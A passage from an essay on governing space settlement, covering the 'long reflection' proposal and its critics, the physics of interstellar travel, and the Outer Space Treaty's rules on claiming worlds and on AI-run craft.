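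The same would be true of a human crew, although they might at least govern themselves. *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency*, a forum essay on space habitats, warns that "physical decentralization does not guarantee political decentralization". Whoever runs a settlement's only air supply can rule it, however far it is from Earth. If an AI runs the air supply, the settlers need to be able to switch the AI off without losing their air.

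### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord would put off the largest of these choices. They want humanity first to reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and then to spend a very long time, called the long reflection, working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Proposed lengths for this period range from centuries to a million years, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*.

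*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill explained the idea. Like Bentham's Bulldog, he thought people today are probably making terrible moral mistakes, since even Aristotle defended slavery. He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, that would be the same share of its lifespan as about seven hours of an 80-year life.

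AI would help with the thinking. MacAskill said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would have AIs supply arguments while people make the judgements, or hand judgement over to machines very gradually. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for relying more on superintelligent philosophers because no human can be trusted to get almost every important moral question right.

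Space settlement is an obvious thing to postpone because it may be very hard to undo. MacAskill thinks star systems could be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first owners might keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would give most of the stars to the most powerful groups at the time, and a government auction would give most of them to the richest.

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in the 2021 Overcoming Bias post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that much irreversible change comes from many small choices that add up over decades, so preventing it for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He also warned that people might grow used to a static society, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

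Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could even begin such a reflection. They might need a world government to remove the risk of nuclear war, and might need to enhance their own minds to reflect well, but the reflection is supposed to examine whether to do such things. Anyone who expected a rival to break the pause and claim the stars would have a reason to go first. Stocker also suspects that there is no single answer. Athens and Sparta each achieved things that the other's way of life ruled out, and more thinking might not show which was better.

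Andrew Kao suggests that settlers could do their reflecting during the journey, which may take thousands of years. They could think about what kind of society to build, but they would find it very hard to turn back. A ship that carries on has to slow down once, whereas one that turns back has to stop, speed up again and stop at home. If each change of speed required a starting mass ten times the final mass, a rocket able to turn back would have to begin its cruise at 1,000 times its final mass instead of ten times.

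A shorter and narrower pause is easier to defend. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests delaying widespread settlement and making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He also wants major new laws to lapse after perhaps 20 years unless lawmakers renew them. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Even Hanson grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. People could still build a base on Mars during the pause, and a generation that disagreed with the pause could let it end.

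Stocker's worry about rivals would remain, but cheating might be hard to hide. At a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram of a ship has about as much kinetic energy as seven Hiroshima bombs. Other governments would probably notice a launch of thousands of tonnes at that speed, though they could miss a probe weighing a few grams.

### Who may claim a world

The main international law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Orbital Radar counts 118 countries as parties, including all the major spacefaring nations. Article I allows every state to explore and use space, but requires that this be done "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Article II bars any nation from appropriating the Moon or another celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way.

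The United States could therefore build a town on Mars but could not claim Mars as its territory. American law would still apply to the townspeople. Under Article VIII, each state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it has registered and their personnel. Article VI makes states responsible for private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. A settler who went to Mars with an American company would probably remain under American authority, and The Space Review raises the question of whether such people would face taxation without representation.

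The treaty has no procedure for choosing between worlds or for sharing the benefits. But Article IX requires states to avoid harmful contamination and to show due regard for one another's interests, which could restrict Wordsworth's forests. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they extract in space, but MacAskill says it is uncertain which private uses would break the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty also makes no provision for AI. It treats a robot ship as an "object", so the state that registered the ship keeps legal control of it even at Proxima, where the state would have almost no control in practice. Even if Prisco's robots turned out to be people, their owners on Earth would still own them under Article VIII.

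The ban on claiming worlds is also easier to escape than it looks, because any party can leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. A government that gave notice on the day it launched a ship to Proxima would be out of the treaty 41 years before the ship arrived. Lawyers might argue, however, that the ban has become a custom that binds everyone.
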